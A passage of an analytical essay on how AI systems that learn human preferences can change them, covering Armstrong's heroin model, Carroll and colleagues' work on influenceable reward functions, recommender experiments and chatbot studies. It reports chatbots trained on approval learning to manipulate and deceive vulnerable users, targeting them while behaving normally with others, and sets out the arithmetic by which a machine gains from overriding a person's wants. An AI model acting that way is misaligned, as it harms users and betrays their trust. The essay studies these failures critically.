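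The mother also can't undo the change, and few people think worse of parenthood for that. The drinker could undo his on any evening, so his stated preference for being sober is more convincing. Whether the wirehead's change is reversible depends on what we mean by the word. Pugh distinguishes effects that are merely temporary from those that a person can control. The surgeon can switch off the current, but the wirehead can control it only by acting on what she wants, and the current makes her want to keep it. Some effects may not even be temporary. Pugh cites a study of patients with movement disorders in which benefits persisted after more than four and a half years of stimulation ended.

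Being able to switch off the current would be more useful if it didn't depend on the wired woman wanting to. People who agreed to have an implant could agree to one that switched itself off for a month each year and restarted only if they chose that at the end of the month. If someone chose the current every year after a month with her family, we would have a much better reason to respect her choice than we have with the woman in the story. If she begged the surgeon each December, while the current was on, to disable the timer, but was always relieved in January, while it was off, that he had refused, he would have a good reason to go on refusing.

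## When the observer can also change the person

An observer who only watches a person may be wrong about what she wants, but his mistake doesn't change her. If he can also act on her, he may change her behaviour and then treat the new behaviour as evidence of what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann give a mild example: a machine-learning system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Stronger versions are propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery, which was used to put in the woman's implant.

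### The heroin model

*Heroin model*, a post by Armstrong, describes a machine that can either force heroin on a person or leave her alone. She then does one of five things, ranging from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. If the machine leaves her alone, she moderately avoids heroin, and if it injects her, she desperately seeks more.

The machine starts without this information, but it has a list of preferences she might have. In five of them, her attitude to heroin stays the same whether or not the machine has injected her. She might like it a lot or a little, dislike it a lot or a little, or not care. In another twenty, her attitude depends on whether she has been injected. That makes twenty-five in total, since there are five possible attitudes in each case.

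The machine assumes that she always acts rationally to get what she wants. It treats simple wants as more likely than conditional ones, and it starts with a strong belief that people think heroin is bad. It therefore expects an injection to be bad for her and does not give her one.

Now suppose that before deciding, the machine learns exactly how she would behave in each case. If she is rational, only one of the twenty-five combinations fits her behaviour, the one in which she strongly wants heroin if injected and mildly wants to avoid it if not. If satisfying a strong want scores 2 and satisfying a mild one scores 1, injecting her now scores higher, so the machine injects her.

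So the machine made a worse choice once it could predict her better. Until then, its initial belief about heroin had protected her. It assumed the wrong planner, because a person on heroin may be acting on a craving that has overwritten her wants. If the machine had allowed for that, it would have learned nothing about her wants from what she did after an injection. But, as with the smoker, observing her behaviour will not correct its assumption about the planner.

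The machine also treats her wants as a fixed fact about her that it can't influence, but it can still have a reason to tamper with her. If what she wants depends on what the machine does, the machine can choose which of her possible wants she ends up with.

### Three readings of the same behaviour

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann describe such cases using planners and reward functions. Suppose a machine decides whether the woman gets her implant. If it leaves her alone, she pursues her old life rationally. If it wires her, she behaves in whatever way best serves some substitute wants, in this case wants for the current. Three accounts of her fit both kinds of behaviour:

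- She is rational throughout, and her wants are conditional. She wants her old life if she is unwired and the current if she is wired.
- She has the same conditional wants, but the implant now controls what she does. By coincidence, it makes her do exactly what satisfies them.
- She wants her old life throughout, and the implant forces her to act against that want.

We can rule out the claim that she is always rational and always wants her old life, because she would then ask the surgeon to remove the implant.

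The third account is the one on which the machine has overridden her. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides a person's reward function R if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that function. If the machine imposes the behaviour π^a, the regret is

V*_R − V_R^(π^a).

Regret is again the best she could have got minus what she gets, with both measured by her original wants. If her old life was worth 10 and the wired life is worth 9, the regret is 1.

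This definition measures how much worse off an override leaves her, but we can apply it only after choosing an account of what she wants. On the first two accounts, the implant gives her what she wants and causes no regret, whereas leaving her alone might cause a lot.

The definition also has no natural baseline. If the machine could make the smoker perfectly rational but doesn't, she goes on smoking when she would rather quit, and that counts as overriding her too. A machine that forced her to quit by operating on her brain might not count as overriding her, though most people would object that it had bypassed her own decision. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

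### When overriding has the higher expected value

A machine might override the woman even if it were nearly certain that the substitute wants weren't hers. Let ε be the probability it gives to the conditional account, on which she would really have the substitute wants once wired. Overriding her has the higher expected value if

ε V*_(R^a) + (1 − ε) V_R^(π^a) > V*_R,

where R^a is the reward function for the substitute wants.

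Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10. Overriding her is worth 9 by her original wants and 120 by the substitute wants, which have a probability of only 0.01. The expected value of overriding her is then

0.01 × 120 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.11.

This is more than 10, so the machine overrides her. With these values, it would do so at any probability above about 0.9%. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs the low probability that God exists.

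The machine can also choose which substitute wants to give her, and it will look for ones that are very easy to satisfy and do her little harm by her original standards. If she is less than fully rational to begin with, leaving her alone is worth less than 10, so the machine could gain by taking control even to pursue her original wants more efficiently. Smitha Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't blindly obey her. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument.

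### The objection that the scale has no fixed level

The figure of 120 is the weak point in this calculation. A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that the person never chooses whether the machine injects her. Her behaviour after an injection shows how she ranks the options she then has, but not whether any of them is better than the life she would have had otherwise. If we subtract 1,000 from the value of everything that can happen to her after an injection, her ranking of those options stays the same and so does her behaviour.

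The same is true of the substitute wants in the example. If we subtract 1,000 from their value, the expected value of overriding her becomes

0.01 × (120 − 1,000) + 0.99 × 9 = 0.11.

The machine now leaves her alone. In fact, subtracting anything more than 11 would reverse its decision.

Suppose instead that the machine chose substitute wants that were also worth 120 but made her behave exactly as she would have anyway. Overriding her would then score 0.01 × 120 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.1, which is even higher than before, although she would go on living her old life. The gain would come only from scoring her new wants on a more generous scale.

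Armstrong agreed that the machine would need a way to put different wants on a common scale. (His paper with Mindermann limits every reward to between −1 and 1, which rules out subtracting 1,000 but not smaller shifts.) He had meant the machine to treat desperate heroin-seeking as a sign that life after an injection was very rewarding. The commenter asked why it wasn't a sign that going without heroin had become very unpleasant, and Armstrong conceded this was a good point.

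The commenter suggested looking at whether a person tries to bring about the change or prevent it. If she does neither, the machine should treat the two lives as equally good, so it has no reason to inject her. This sensible rule would have protected the woman when she refused the implant. But a month later she resists having it removed, so the machine would still have to decide which of her choices to follow.

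Armstrong also thought that such a machine would eventually wirehead the person. Once she was on heroin, it could offer her more heroin for saying that her true reward function was whatever it suggested. If it assumed she was rational, it could treat her answer as proof. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have the same flaw, because it would still leave the level of the scale undetermined.

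The objection shows that the machine needn't inject her, but it doesn't give the machine a reason not to. Whether it injects her depends on how its designers set the scale, perhaps without realising it. Learning more about her behaviour can still remove the machine's original reason for leaving her alone. To replace that reason, the designers need another normative assumption, about how to compare what a person wants before a change with what she wants after it.

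### Which wants should the machine serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks what a machine should aim at if its actions can change a person's reward function. The paper simplifies the problem by assuming that the machine already knows every reward function the person could come to have and what would produce each one.

In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. Ordinary Bob scores each day of conspiracy theories at −100 and each day without them at 10. Conspiracist Bob scores them at 100 and −100. Over three days, the totals depend on whose scores the machine uses:

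| Scores used | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

A machine that judges each day by how Bob feels that day will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 100 on the first day, while he still objects, but gains 100 on each of the next two. Using his final scores is worse, because this ignores his original objection, and the machine would influence him even if it had only one day.

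Both results depend on comparing one Bob's scores with the other's, so the objection to the heroin model applies here too. If we subtract 1,000 from all of conspiracist Bob's scores, the machine will do nothing under either criterion. Carroll and colleagues accept that such comparisons are disputed. Asking ordinary Bob to exaggerate his dislike until it outweighed any later enjoyment wouldn't help, because conspiracist Bob could exaggerate too, and neither would have reason to stop.

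Using Bob's initial scores avoids this comparison and protects him in the example. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine first learns his wants, it will steer him towards remaining one and draw him back in if he loses interest. Serving a person's initial wants can also make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that went by his initial wants would push him into poetry and keep him there.

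A more cautious criterion lets the machine act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the machine doing nothing. If several policies pass, the machine should choose one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This criterion compares each Bob's scores only with that Bob's other scores, so it doesn't matter where either scale starts. It rules out the conspiracy theories, because ordinary Bob would rather the machine did nothing.

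The criterion can also rule out help that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. A machine could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want that now, but once she is exercising she will feel energetic and be glad of such nudges, even ones that come when she is tired. If her scores are the same as Bob's, the criterion forbids the nudge.

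Mathematically, Bob's and Diana's cases are identical. Anyone who thinks the machine should leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch must rely on something the mathematics doesn't include, such as the view that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't. One could reply that a better description would include this difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that, but doubt that designers could list everything that matters in every situation a machine might meet.

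They compare eight criteria. One uses the wants a person would have developed without the machine, but under it the machine would still push Derek into poetry. Another allows only actions that don't change how the person's wants develop, which often means doing nothing. A third uses whichever wants the designers consider correct, so they must first decide which wants those are.

The remaining criterion makes the machine consider only the immediate future. That would stop it from accepting a loss on Bob's first day for later gains, but it could encourage clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the reader's trust later. Looking further ahead solves the clickbait problem but brings back the incentive to change Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, a machine that scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment will always try to change the person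 if it looks far enough ahead and the change raises the long-run average score it can get.

They conclude that every criterion either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, but one is enough to show that a criterion can fail. The examples don't show how often a criterion would fail with real people.

Requiring agreement would have ruled out giving the woman the implant. It would also stop a machine that found her already wired from removing the implant, because she now objects. The criterion favours whatever happens when the machine does nothing, which here means leaving in place what somebody else did to her.

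We could also ask a person directly how she is willing to be changed. Franklin and colleagues call such wishes "preference-change preferences", and Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't represent them explicitly. The woman might accept changes from raising her daughter and reject any from an electrode. Once she had the electrode, though, she might no longer object to it.

### Measured influence in recommender systems

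Recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, songs or posts to show people, already learn from behaviour they influence. Companies usually use clicks and viewing to infer what users want. Franklin and colleagues report that many have stopped using people's own ratings because these predict behaviour less well. If a system shows someone more of what she clicked on, she may click on more of it and perhaps come to prefer it. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come close to serving moment-by-moment wants, the criterion under which Bob became a conspiracy theorist.

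What people choose is easier to measure than whether their wants have changed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, the researchers randomly made one kind of title more prominent, such as films rather than series, and others less so. This is a good test of how recommendations affect viewing, but someone who watches more films because they are more prominent may still want what she wanted before.

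*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment that comes closer to the feedback loop. A platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommendation algorithm learned from their new behaviour. The algorithm kept showing them different material after the campaign ended, which made the platform more engaging in a lasting way. The researchers found several kinds of evidence for this, including shifts in the categories of material in users' feeds.

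The persistent change could mean that the campaign changed what people wanted. It could also mean that the campaign revealed interests they already had, and the study suggests using such campaigns to discover "latent preferences". Either way, the users would click on the new material and the algorithm would keep supplying it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as what the same people chose away from the platform.

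### Chatbots and users' approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to using a person's final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if developers trained a chatbot directly on users' approval. Some of their simulated users approved of answers that encouraged them to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give such answers. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them from clues about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some settings and backfired in others.

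These results show that training on approval can reward manipulation, but the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would approve of. In one test, the users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful advice, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of a chatbot to vary how much it tried to form a relationship with the user. In one randomised trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the distant versions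 more engaging over time.

Users of the relationship-seeking versions nevertheless became more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, their sadness grew faster over the month, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking, a far milder version of what happened to Portenoy's patient. But the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and wanting to keep a familiar companion isn't necessarily a craving.

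The trial does show why a developer should be careful about relying on users' early approval. Someone who measured how engaging people found the chatbot in the first session would have overestimated how much they would like its friendliness a month later. Their ratings of its helpfulness were more stable, and they rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to judgements or actions that didn't reflect her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

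In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. This fits the worry that training on approval could encourage such conversations. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, it could also mean that some people really want to hand over certain decisions. These conversations seemed to make up a growing share of the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

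The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. In some cases, though, users sent personal messages that the chatbot had drafted, then came back and expressed regret. One said, "It wasn't me." An observer who had only the approval ratings would have missed this regret.
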